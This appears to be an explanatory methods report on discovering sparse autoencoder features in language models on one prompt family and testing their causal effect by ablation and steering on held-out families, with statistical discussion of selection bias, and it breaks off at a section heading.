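# Discovering sparse autoencoder features on one condition and testing their causal role on held-out conditions

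## Background: features, interventions and the design in outline

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in a piece of code, but showing that a feature makes the model behave in a certain way requires an experiment. In the design this report covers, researchers find a feature on one kind of prompt, fix every remaining choice, and then alter the feature on kinds of prompt they did not use to find it.

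### What an SAE computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds one list of numbers per token, the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$. The individual numbers rarely correspond to anything recognisable. An SAE takes in $\mathbf{x}$ and produces a much longer list, most of whose entries are zero. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the encoder computes for each feature $j$, out of $M$ features in all,

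$$a_j(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_j),$$

where $\mathbf{w}_j$ and $c_j$ come out of training and the function ReLU keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} a_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_j .$$

The number $a_j(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's activation on that token, and the vector $\mathbf{d}_j$ is its direction. The activation varies from token to token, but the direction and the offset $\mathbf{b}$ are fixed once training ends.

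Training minimises the average, over a large sample of tokens, of

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{M} a_j(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\| .$$

The first term measures how badly the sum misses the original vector. The second is the sparsity penalty. It grows with the total activation, so minimising it drives most activations to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy training gives up for sparsity. The penalty includes the length $\|\mathbf{d}_j\|$ because otherwise training could lower it by shrinking all the activations and lengthening all the directions, without making anything sparser. After training, it is convenient to rescale so that every direction has length one and the activation carries the whole magnitude; the equations below assume this. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant whose encoder sets everything below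 a learned threshold to zero and whose penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their activations.

The reconstruction is never exact, and the reconstruction error $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ can be large. The three SAEs of Templeton and colleagues had about 1, 4 and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a given token, and their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports an error of 1 to 15% of the variance for a far smaller model. A search among features cannot find any part of a behaviour that depends on the error, and in bad cases this is most of the behaviour. For example, *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of cultural reasoning, reports two models for which the error exceeded the variation between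 the inputs under study at almost every layer.

### Altering a feature

To learn what a feature does, researchers change it in the middle of the model's computation and let the later layers run on. There are two basic ways. Ablation replaces the feature's activation with a reference value $r$:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(r - a_j(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_j .$$

With $r = 0$ the feature's contribution disappears. With $r$ equal to the feature's mean over some set of prompts, the feature stays on at a typical level but no longer carries information about the prompt at hand. Steering adds a chosen multiple $s$ of the direction:

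$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + s\,\mathbf{d}_j .$$

Both equations start from $\mathbf{x}$ and leave the reconstruction error unchanged. Feeding an edited $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ to the later layers instead would also remove that error. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that the measured effect would then mix the effect of the edit with the damage from reconstruction.

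Zero-ablation changes nothing on a token where the feature is inactive, so it can only show what the feature contributes where it is already active. Steering can activate the feature on any token. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly associates ablation with necessity and steering with sufficiency. It adds that both hold only under the tested conditions, since another feature may compensate for the ablated one on different prompts.

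### Why accompaniment is weak evidence of cause

Researchers usually find features by running the model on prompts that show the behaviour and prompts that do not, then looking for features that are active on the first set but not the second. A feature can meet this criterion and still have no effect on the output, because later layers may not use its direction.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give the example of an activation vector with two coordinates that are always equal across natural prompts, where the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of one, but steering along it has no effect. More natural prompts would not reveal this, because the coordinates would still be equal. Only an edit that changes one without the other can separate their effects. Guo and colleagues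 prove more generally that if an edit moves the activations in a direction in which natural prompts never vary, observation alone cannot determine the size or sign of its effect without strong assumptions about how the rest of the network responds.

In real models, a feature's rank by a discovery method or by activation can be a poor guide to its causal effect. Gemma-2-9B, one of Google's open models, assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Guo and colleagues applied a discovery method to this task and selected 39 features. Zero-ablating the top feature barely changed that probability, but zero-ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, so the 23rd had been suppressing the correct answer. They chose this example after the fact as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals occur. Templeton and colleagues compared activation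 with the effect of ablation across the active features of two prompts and found a correlation of only 0.12. One of the prompts required Claude 3 Sonnet to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The California feature had one of the five largest effects on the answer but ranked 97th by activation.

A very strong association may not indicate a large causal effect either. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested ten features of the small model GPT-2, each of which responded to one person's name in one grammatical role. The two most selective features had the two smallest effects under ablation, and the correlation between selectivity and effect over all ten was −0.56. This is suggestive at most, since with ten data points a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 in size to reach the usual 5% level, but it doesn't support the assumption that the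 most selective feature is the most influential. In a different task, *The Culture Within* found that the features it examined predicted a model's response on held-out records far better than they controlled it, even though the interventions changed the wording of at least 83% of the answers and so did affect the output.

### The candidate causal unit

A feature found by such a search is a candidate causal unit, meaning that someone has proposed, but nobody has yet shown, that altering it changes a stated behaviour. The proposal has three parts: a feature, an intervention and a behaviour. "Feature 7,120 controls refusal" (the number is arbitrary) specifies only the feature. An experiment could contradict the more precise claim that zero-ablating feature 7,120 on every token of the question lowers the model's odds of declining.

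The hypothesis should specify the intervention because different edits of the same feature can give different results. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), some features were labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on the texts that activated them most, but steering them also produced a contemplative voice in one model and a collective "we" in another. Three other features could each substitute for the others, so suppressing one had little effect, but suppressing all three reduced answers on unrelated tasks to placeholder text. Munigety found that GPT-2 was still correct on 98% of prompts after fifteen name features were removed at once, although removing a single one had a measurable effect on the prompts that contained its name. Ablating a feature that the model uses may therefore show no effect if the model has another way to produce the same output.

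The behaviour needs an outcome measure and a range of prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that earlier work found steering effects that varied with the input and the wording of the prompt, and that sometimes ran opposite to the intended direction. If a candidate feature passes a test on one kind of prompt, the result therefore holds only for that kind. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a well-controlled effect supports a claim about the manipulation, but that explaining the unmodified model takes further evidence, because an edit can send a signal along a route the model does not ordinarily use.

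### The design in five steps

An item is one prompt or one matched pair of prompts. A stimulus family is a set of items that present the same concept through the same kind of content, wording or task. The discovery condition is the family that researchers use to search for features, together with the contrast they use in that search. A held-out family is one that did not influence any choice made before the final test.

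1. Run the model on the items of the discovery condition and rank every feature by how well its activation, or an estimate of its effect, separates the two sides of the contrast.
2. Choose a shortlist of candidates from the top of the ranking.
3. On a tuning set, which shares no items with the test data, settle what is still open: the layer, the strength of steering, any thresholds, the exact outcome measure.
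4. Fix all of this in writing, including the direction of the effect that the hypothesis predicts and the result that would count against it.
5. Intervene on the held-out families, which form the test set, and evaluate the fixed choices there without revising them.

Parts of this design are common practice. Ferrando and colleagues used 50% of their data to find features, 10% for validation and 40% for testing. They chose the steering strength on the validation data and compared their features with ten random ones. Guo and colleagues chose features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on another 1,755. In both studies, however, the test prompts came from the same families as the discovery prompts. Ferrando and colleagues selected features by their worst score across players, films, songs and cities. This is a sensible way to find a general feature, but it leaves none of the four families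 for an independent test.

The fifth step requires an intervention because a feature can still activate on the new families but have a weaker causal effect. When Munigety reworded his prompts, all ten name features still activated strongly, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits (a logit is the raw score the model gives to a possible next token).

### The running example

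The later steps use an invented study as an example. Its researchers want to know whether some feature makes a model decline questions it cannot answer. They have an SAE with 16,384 features at one layer. This is an ordinary size, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used publicly released SAEs of the same width. Each item pairs a question the model cannot answer with a similar one it can, and the items fall into six families.

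| Family | Unanswerable version | Answerable version |
|---|---|---|
| Invented people | Where was the chemist Orsola Tennick born? | Where was the chemist Marie Curie born? |
| Passages that lack the answer | A paragraph on the cost of a bridge, then: who designed it? | The same, with the designer's name in the paragraph |
| Equations with an unknown variable | If x + y = 12, what is x? | If x + y = 12 and y = 5, what is x? |
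| Events after the training data ended | Who won last month's election? | Who won the US election of 1960? |
| Missing attachments | Summarise the attached contract (no file) | The same request, with the contract |
| False presuppositions | Who was the first person to walk on Mars? | Who was the first person to walk on the Moon? |

Invented people are the discovery condition. The tuning set consists of further items about invented people, so the other five families stay held out.

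The families resemble kinds of question that researchers already study. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 20 datasets, has separate categories for false premises, events too recent for the training data and contexts that lack a key detail. Its definition of abstention also suits the example, under which a response declines if it does not answer directly, whether by admitting ignorance, expressing uncertainty or pointing out what is wrong with the question.

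The outcome is the change in the log-odds of declining. If the model declines item $i$ with probability $p_i$ before the intervention and $p_i'$ after it, the effect on that item is

$$\Delta_i = \ln\frac{p_i'}{1-p_i'} - \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} .$$

The hypothesis predicts a negative $\Delta_i$ under ablation and a positive one under steering. Log-odds matter because families start from different levels. For example, the models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested abstained almost perfectly on one dataset and almost never on another. An intervention that multiplies the odds of declining by 3.5 raises a probability of 0.30 to 0.60, but raises a probability of 0.90 only to 0.97. The second increase is about a quarter of the first in percentage points, but both are 1.25 in log-odds.

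Every unanswerable question in the discovery condition contains an unfamiliar name, which is a cue, a surface property that accompanies the concept in some families without being the concept. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that responds to such names. It was active on made-up players and song titles, and even on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Steering with it made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and in their illustration the model also refused a question about a well-known basketball player. In the invented study, such a feature would rank near the top and could pass any test on fresh invented names. The equations contain no names, so if the feature detects unfamiliar names, ablating it there should barely change the odds of declining.

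It is an open question whether any single feature could cover all six families. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) gives some reason to expect one. It found a single direction that detected unanswerable questions across several datasets, and intervening along that direction induced abstention, though the direction was built from labelled examples rather than taken from an SAE. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) is less encouraging. All 147 refusals it recorded from Qwen3-1.7B came on questions about events after the training cutoff, and the one feature that passed its causal test worked by writing the token that opens a refusal.

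## Ranking candidates on the discovery condition

The first two steps of the design narrow thousands of features to a shortlist. Which features make the shortlist depends on how closely the paired questions match, how the researchers combine activations across tokens, and above all whether the score measures a feature's activation or estimates the effect of changing it.

### Matching the two sides of the contrast

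Any difference between the two sets of prompts can give a feature a high score. If unanswerable questions asked where invented chemists were born and answerable ones asked for the plot of *Hamlet*, features for chemistry and birthplaces would rank highly. A good contrast changes the concept and keeps length, topic and wording fixed. Marks and colleagues used pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", which differ only in grammatical number, to study how a model chooses between "is" and "are".

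Guo and colleagues used prompts that called for many different answers and varied in length. When they fitted a linear predictor to all the prompts of a task at once, differences between answers and between lengths accounted for 63 to 82% of the median feature's coefficient, depending on the model. They therefore compared prompts only within groups that shared the task, the answer and the number of tokens.

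The hypothetical study also needs to count tokens rather than words. Munigety found that GPT-2 splits names such as Mortimer and Bartholomew into two or three tokens, and an invented surname will often take more tokens than a famous one.

Matching can't remove a cue that appears in every item on one side, such as the unfamiliar names of the invented people. The researchers could instead use the same invented name on both sides, adding a sentence that gives Orsola Tennick's birthplace in one version and her field of study in the other. The contrast would then not raise the rank of a feature for unfamiliar names. But these items closely resemble the family of passages that lack the answer, so that family could no longer count as held out.

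### Pooling activations over tokens

A twelve-token question gives each feature twelve activations, which must be reduced to one number to score the feature. Researchers can use the activation on the final token, the maximum over all tokens, or the mean. The model is about to begin its answer at the final token, so activations there are suited to finding features that represent what it will do next. They miss a feature that is active only on "Tennick". The maximum detects that feature, but it tends to be higher on longer prompts because they contain more tokens. The mean also reflects the feature, but less strongly as the prompt gets longer. Using prompts of equal length removes both biases within the discovery condition, but not from a comparison with a family of long passages.

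Guo and colleagues found that a predictor based on the final token predicted no change from ablation for 9 to 53% of feature-task pairs, depending on the model. Averaging over tokens reduced this share to at most 2%.

### Scores based on activation

Let $A^{+}_{ij}$ be the pooled activation of feature $j$ on the unanswerable version of item $i$, and $A^{-}_{ij}$ its activation on the answerable version. The difference in firing frequency over $n$ items is the share of unanswerable versions on which the feature is active, minus the same share for answerable versions:

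$$f_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[A^{+}_{ij}>\theta]-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[A^{-}_{ij}>\theta].$$

The threshold $\theta$ is often zero. Cohen's $d$, which some researchers have used to pick out features for reasoning, divides the difference between the two mean activations by their typical spread:

$$d_j = \frac{\bar{A}^{+}_{j}-\bar{A}^{-}_{j}}{\sqrt{(s_{j+}^{2}+s_{j-}^{2})/2}},$$

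where $s_{j+}^{2}$ and $s_{j-}^{2}$ are the variances on the two sides. Here are three invented features on six items, with $\theta=0$.

| Feature | Activations, unanswerable | Activations, answerable | Difference in firing frequency | Cohen's $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 6, 0, 5, 7, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 2.06 |
| B | 9, 11, 10, 12, 10, 8 | 6, 7, 5, 6, 7, 5 | 0.00 | 3.38 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 13, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

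Feature A is active on five of the six unanswerable versions and one of the six answerable ones, so its difference in firing frequency is 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67. Its mean activation is 5 on the unanswerable versions and 0.5 on the answerable ones, with variances of 8 and 1.5, so $d = 4.5/\sqrt{4.75} = 2.06$.

The two scores rank the features in opposite orders. Firing frequency ranks C first, although on five items C is so weakly active that zero-ablation would barely change the model's state. Firing frequency also depends on the threshold. Munigety counted a feature as active only above 1.0, and under that rule C's score falls from 1.00 to 0.17. Cohen's $d$ ranks B first because B's activation is consistently higher on unanswerable questions. But B is also active on answerable questions, so ablating it would change the model's state on both.

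A third score comes from a probe, a simple predictor that researchers fit to the activations. For a single feature, the probe coefficient is the slope of a straight line through the data:

$$\beta_j = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(A_j, y)}{\mathrm{var}(A_j)}.$$

If $y$ is the label, 1 for unanswerable and 0 for answerable, the slope follows from the difference in means and the overall variance. If $y$ is the log-odds of declining, the slope also predicts the effect of editing the activation. With a slope of 0.25, lowering the activation from 5 to 0 should lower the log-odds by 1.25, but only if the association is causal. The slope also depends on the probe's other inputs. When Guo and colleagues added the same feature's values at other tokens, the coefficient at the final token changed sign for 108 of 361 combinations of feature and task.

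### Scores based on estimated effect

Ranking SAE features by an estimate of their causal effect goes back to the sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues. A sparse feature circuit is the set of features and connections between them that has the largest estimated effect on a chosen outcome $m$. For a matched pair, they wanted to know how much $m$ changes when the model processes one version but feature $j$ takes its activation from the other. Measuring this directly takes a separate run of the model for every feature whose activation differs between the two versions.

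Attribution patching replaces those runs with a gradient. The gradient gives the rate at which $m$ changes as each activation changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network supplies it for every feature. Multiplying the rate by the size of the edit gives the estimate

$$\widehat{E}_j = \sum_t \big(a'_{j,t}-a_{j,t}\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_{j,t}}, \qquad \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_{j,t}} = \mathbf{d}_j\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_t} m,$$

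where $a_{j,t}$ is the activation on token $t$ and $a'_{j,t}$ the value that replaces it. Setting $a'_{j,t}=0$ estimates the effect of zero-ablation. Suppose a feature has activation 5 on "Tennick" and zero elsewhere, and each extra unit there would raise the log-odds of declining by 0.25. The estimated effect of ablation is then (0 − 5) × 0.25 = −1.25. The number matches the probe's prediction above, but here the 0.25 comes from the model's own later layers and not from a line fitted across prompts.

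Summing effects over tokens also removes the need to pool activations. Marks and colleagues did this for free text. For sentences built on one template, they kept each position separate, so a feature active on both the subject and the verb counted as two units.

A gradient is exact only for very small changes. Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching estimated the effects of most features accurately but underestimated effects in the earliest layers. They therefore used a slower variant, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at ten points between the old activation and the new one. On pairs they had not used for discovery, about 100 features and reconstruction-error terms chosen from the resulting rankings accounted for most of a small model's choice of verb, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 individual neurons. They left the first third of the circuit out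 of this test because early features tend to respond to particular words, and the new pairs contained different words.

Ranking features by effect does not correct for a poor contrast. In another experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. They searched for the features with the largest estimated effect on the classifier's accuracy and found 67. They judged 55 of these irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women. Because the classifier was using gender, a correct estimate of effect ranked gender features near the top.

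### Why activation data leave the effect open

The proof by Guo and colleagues that observation alone can't settle an intervention's effect applies to every score computed from activations. Given a model's recorded activations and outputs on a set of prompts, one can alter the function that the later layers compute by adding a term that is zero on every recorded activation but grows along some direction in which those activations never differ. The altered function reproduces all the recorded outputs, so every firing frequency, Cohen's $d$ and probe coefficient stays the same. But an edit along that direction now has a different effect, which can be made any number, positive or negative, by scaling the added term. The same problem affects more elaborate statistics, since they also depend only on the recorded data. The gradient does help, because it is computed from the actual later layers.

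Most edits leave the range of the recorded data. Guo and colleagues grouped their test prompts by task, answer and length. No group had more than eleven prompts, so the differences within a group span at most ten dimensions of a space with hundreds or thousands. For the median feature, more than 99.9% of the length of a steering edit lay outside that span, partly because the groups were small. The proof doesn't show how misleading activation scores are in a real model, so Guo and colleagues tested this in experiments on four pairs of a model and an SAE.

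| Model | SAE layer | Features in the SAE | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 | 24,576 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 16,384 | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 131,072 | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 32,768 | 97% | 35% |

The prompts came from eleven tasks, including capitals, birthplaces, antonyms and simple arithmetic. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to select features, then zero-ablated the selected features one at a time on prompts from a held-out set of 1,755. The last two columns show how often each method correctly predicted whether the log-probability of the correct answer would rise or fall, counting only cases where that log-probability changed.

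The probes scored worse than chance because they used only the final token. When the feature was inactive there, they predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong. Probes on activations averaged over tokens avoid this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign from the gradient estimate in 34 to 54% of cases on three of the models, which is not much better than chance. On Llama the figure was about 16%, based on only 23 combinations of feature and task.

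The gradient also had an advantage because it came from the same prompt as the ablation, while the probe's slope came from other prompts. Guo and colleagues also tried the average gradient of the other prompts in the group. Its mean error was 0.03 to 0.12 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.20 to 0.33 for the probe, so the gradient kept most of its lead in accuracy.

The probes also greatly overestimated the size of steering effects, which matters as much as their sign for a ranking. For features chosen by a more elaborate activation-based method, the gradient estimate of steering was typically 3 to 5% of the probe coefficient. Experiments with small steering steps agreed almost exactly with the gradient estimate. But with steps five times a feature's maximum activation, the estimate was off by more than half its own size for 65 to 74% of these features. Attribution scores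 are therefore a poor guide to the effects of the strong steering that many studies use.

Guo and colleagues compared gradient-based and activation-based scores as ways of choosing features. They used each method to pick up to ten features per task, then ablated each set on prompts not used for the gradient-based choice. The gradient-based sets had a larger effect than sets chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by probe coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task. They outperformed sets chosen by the difference in mean activation, a close relative of Cohen's $d$, in 24 of 28, but this advantage was no longer statistically clear after correction for multiple comparisons. They outperformed sets chosen by the more elaborate activation-based method in 23 of 28, but the interval for the average advantage included zero. Some advantage is expected because the gradient-based method, unlike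 the others, is designed to maximise the effect.

These held-out prompts still came from the same tasks as the selection prompts, and Guo and colleagues left paraphrased templates for several tasks out of the collection. The experiments support using gradients to predict the effect of an intervention on familiar kinds of prompt, but they provide no evidence that a feature chosen by gradient on one prompt family keeps its effect on another.

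### A small study of selectivity and effect

Munigety found a negative correlation between selectivity and ablation effect (−0.56 over ten features). In the study, GPT-2 had to complete sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives an object to the other. Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 features on 2,000 such sentences and looked for features that were more active when a particular person was the recipient than when the same person was the giver. Selectivity is the ratio between a feature's mean activations in these two cases.

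Most of the correlation comes from the features for two names, Sid (ratio 321, effect 0.34 logits) and Eve (ratio 165, effect 0.30 logits). Across the other eight features, the correlation is only −0.24. Munigety writes that the three most selective features had the three smallest effects, but in the study's table, Dan's feature, the least selective of the ten, had a smaller effect than the third most selective.

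The ratio can also become very large simply because the activation in the giver role is close to zero. All ten features had already been chosen for high selectivity, so the result can't show how selectivity relates to effect across the whole SAE. Munigety adds that the model, the SAE and the task are all small.

Another result from the same study is more relevant to shortlists. When Munigety switched to eight names that had not appeared in the training sentences, none of the ten features was the most active one for any of them. Instead, the most active was always one of three other features, each shared by several names. The original ranking had missed these three because it was designed to find a separate feature for each familiar name.

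### Choosing a ranking and a shortlist

Whichever score researchers use, it helps to exclude features that are active on more than, say, 2% of tokens in a sample of ordinary text. Such a feature probably responds to something much broader than unanswerable questions, and ablating it could disturb many outputs. The filter may also remove a broad feature that the model uses when it declines, so the limit should not be too strict. Guo and colleagues applied a related filter to their selection prompts, keeping features whose firing frequency fell within a range they had chosen without looking at the outcome. This left 329 to 679 features per model, or 0.5 to 2.8% of each SAE.

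Ranking features by activation is right when the claim is about detection. A feature used to flag unanswerable questions has to activate on them reliably, but the model doesn't have to use it. Activation scores are also practical when the outcome has no usable gradient. In the invented study, whether a response declines depends on its full text, and gradients do not pass through the sampling of words. The researchers could substitute the log-odds that the response opens with a refusal, but this would favour features close to the output. A Qwen3-1.7B feature that promoted the first token of a refusal would score very well even if it had nothing to do with recognising unanswerable questions.

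When the claim is about an intervention, as it is for a candidate causal unit, the ranking should use the estimated effect of the same edit that the later test will use. This estimate can be inaccurate for large edits, so the features near the top should then be tested with actual interventions on the discovery items.

The invented study can combine these approaches. Its researchers drop features that are common in ordinary text, keep only those with clearly higher activation on the unanswerable versions, and rank the remaining features by attribution patching, using the opening of the response as the outcome. They then ablate each of the top fifty separately, generate full responses, and shortlist the five features whose removal most reduces the log-odds of declining. The measured effects of these five will tend to be too large, because the researchers chose the features with the largest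 measured effects.

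## Why the discovery data cannot confirm the candidate

Using the same data to select a feature and to estimate or test its effect is called circular analysis, or double dipping. Among thousands of features, some will seem to have large effects by chance, so the researchers in the invented study can't report their five candidates' effects on the discovery data as findings.

### Effects from pure noise

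*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) examines the problem in brain imaging, where the search closely resembles a search through an SAE. A scanner records activity in roughly 100,000 small volumes of tissue, called voxels. Researchers select the voxels that respond to their experiment and analyse those in detail.

In one demonstration, volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used all the brain recordings to select voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then divided the recordings in two, fit a simple classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the volunteer's task with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But the same procedure gave equivalent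 results on random numbers. When they selected voxels without using the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, accuracy fell to about 75% for the kind of object and to chance for the task.

The split into halves came too late, because the test half had already influenced the choice of voxels. The same would happen if researchers ranked SAE features on all their prompts and only then set half aside.

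In a second demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated 18,000 voxels with a real effect in 100 of them, which were equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They added noise, searched for voxels more active in A than in D, corrected for the number of tests, and found the right region. They then used the same data to test whether the region responded more to A than to B. The true difference was zero, but the test was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 repetitions, because some voxels at the edge of the region had been selected only after noise raised their values in condition A. A rigorous search therefore doesn't make it safe to test the selected region again on the same data, even if the second test compares different conditions.

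Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked all 134 papers that used this kind of brain imaging in five leading journals in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 gave too little information to judge. They did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, because a paper's main claim might not depend on the circular analysis and they could not measure how large the distortions were.

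Under their policy, researchers first decide whether selection is necessary, since they can instead test every voxel and correct for the number of tests. If it is necessary, they must either show that the selection criterion and the final statistic would be independent if there were no real effect, or select on one data set and test on another. It is easy to assume independence wrongly. For example, suppose researchers select voxels by the sum of their responses to conditions A and B, then test the difference. If the experiment has less data for B, the average for B is noisier, so the selected voxels tend to be those with B overestimated, which biases the difference.

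The discovery and test data may come from the same person, as long as their noise is independent. Likewise, researchers can use the same language model for discovery and testing if the prompts are independent. Two paraphrases of a question about Orsola Tennick are not independent, so they belong on the same side of the split.

### The best of 16,384 chance scores

Suppose that no feature in the SAE really distinguishes unanswerable questions from answerable ones. For feature $j$ and matched pair $i$, let $D_{ij} = A^{+}_{ij} - A^{-}_{ij}$ be the difference in pooled activation, with mean $\bar{D}_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$ over $n$ pairs. The feature's standard score is

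$$z_j = \frac{\bar{D}_j}{s_j/\sqrt{n}} .$$

If a feature has no real difference between conditions, its score is roughly a random draw from the standard normal distribution. The probability that one draw falls below $z$ is $\Phi(z)$, so the probability that $M$ independent draws all fall below $z$ is $\Phi(z)^M$. A single draw exceeds 3.84 with probability 1/16,384, so 16,384 such features will produce one score above 3.84 on average. The expected largest score is slightly higher, about 4.

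With 50 pairs, a score of 4 corresponds to a mean difference of $4/\sqrt{50} = 0.57$ standard deviations of the paired differences (Cohen's $d$ uses the standard deviation of the activations instead). Someone who saw only this feature would calculate that chance produces such a score about once in 30,000 tries. But on 50 fresh pairs its expected difference is zero, because it ranked first through chance variation in the original pairs. Its mean difference on the fresh pairs would fall between −0.28 and 0.28 about 95% of the time.

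A shortlist has the same problem, since even the fifth-highest chance score should be about 3.45, which corresponds to a difference of 0.49 standard deviations. Chance scores can also rank above those of real features. A feature with a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations has an expected score of 2.8, and about 38 of the 16,384 chance scores should be higher than that.

This calculation is rough because SAE features are sparse and correlated. Many features will never activate on the 50 pairs, which leaves fewer that could score high by chance. But the expected maximum falls only slowly as the number of features shrinks. With 500 features, about as many as Guo and colleagues kept per model after filtering, the highest chance score should still be about 3.0, or 0.43 standard deviations. With all 34 million features of Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, it would be about 5.5.

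The normal approximation also fails for features that are active on only a few items. If a feature has the same activation on $k$ of the 50 unanswerable versions and is inactive everywhere else, its score is $\sqrt{49k/(50-k)}$. This is 1 for one item and 2.3 for five, and it first exceeds 4 at thirteen. The standard score therefore keeps the rarest features from ranking at the top, while the ratio of mean activations that Munigety used does not.

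Rare features are also hard to test afterwards. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a search in small open models from the Pythia family. The search first returned twelve "most selective" features, but the tokens they responded to most strongly occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few for an intervention. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026), 14 of 71 features selected on 18 contexts were inactive in all 18 evaluation contexts.

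Correlation lowers the maximum score because features that activate together provide fewer independent chances at a high score. If the 16,384 features moved in groups of ten, the best score would be about 3.4 instead of 4. But a single accident of wording could then raise the scores of a whole group, so that several related features at the top of the ranking look like independent confirmations.

Researchers can estimate the inflation for their own SAE by simulation. They flip a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its two labels, then rerun the entire ranking and record the highest score. They repeat this several hundred times. The swaps preserve the sparsity and most of the correlation. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend a similar check on data known to contain no effect, but warn that passing it doesn't prove an analysis is free of circularity. Formal corrections for multiple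 tests address the same problem, with some loss of statistical power.

### Selecting by measured ablation effects

Replacing activation scores with interventions does not solve this. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) points out that the multiple-testing problem remains when researchers use causal interventions to evaluate thousands of features. Companies have the same problem when they run many randomised experiments on their websites and launch the versions with the largest measured gains. Each experiment gives an unbiased estimate, but the estimates for the winners are too high on average, a bias known as the winner's curse. According to *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025), this bias grows with the sampling noise and the selection threshold, and shrinks as the true effect gets larger.

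In the invented study, the researchers chose five features from fifty. Suppose the effect of ablating each of the fifty varies across questions with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. The mean effect over 50 questions then has a standard error of 0.14. If none of the features had a real effect, the largest measured reduction would still be about 0.32 on average, and the mean of the top five about 0.24. On fresh questions, the expected reduction for the same features would be zero.

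Usually some features will have real effects. Let $\delta_j$ be the true average effect of ablating feature $j$ across all questions of this kind, and $\bar{\Delta}_j$ its measured average. If the true effects of the fifty features follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the measurement has standard error $\sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_j \mid \bar{\Delta}_j\big] = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\big(\bar{\Delta}_j-\mu\big).$$

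When $\tau$ equals $\sigma$, half of a candidate's lead over the average feature should disappear on fresh questions. When the true effects vary much more than the measurement errors, almost all of the lead should remain. The formula does not account for the bias introduced when the researchers used the same questions to choose the fifty features by attribution patching.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how models explain their own answers, avoided the problem by choosing a layer without looking at the effects of interventions, on the grounds that doing so would bias the later test. It used the layer where a planted cue was easiest to recover from the activations, but the model may not use the cue at that layer.

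Researchers can select by effect without that bias if they use separate prompts for selection and testing. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) did this for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. It ranked heads by the effect of replacing their output, fixed the chosen set, and built the replacement values from a second set of prompts. It then measured the final effect on further prompts with different names and sentence templates.

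### The objection that a model has no measurement noise

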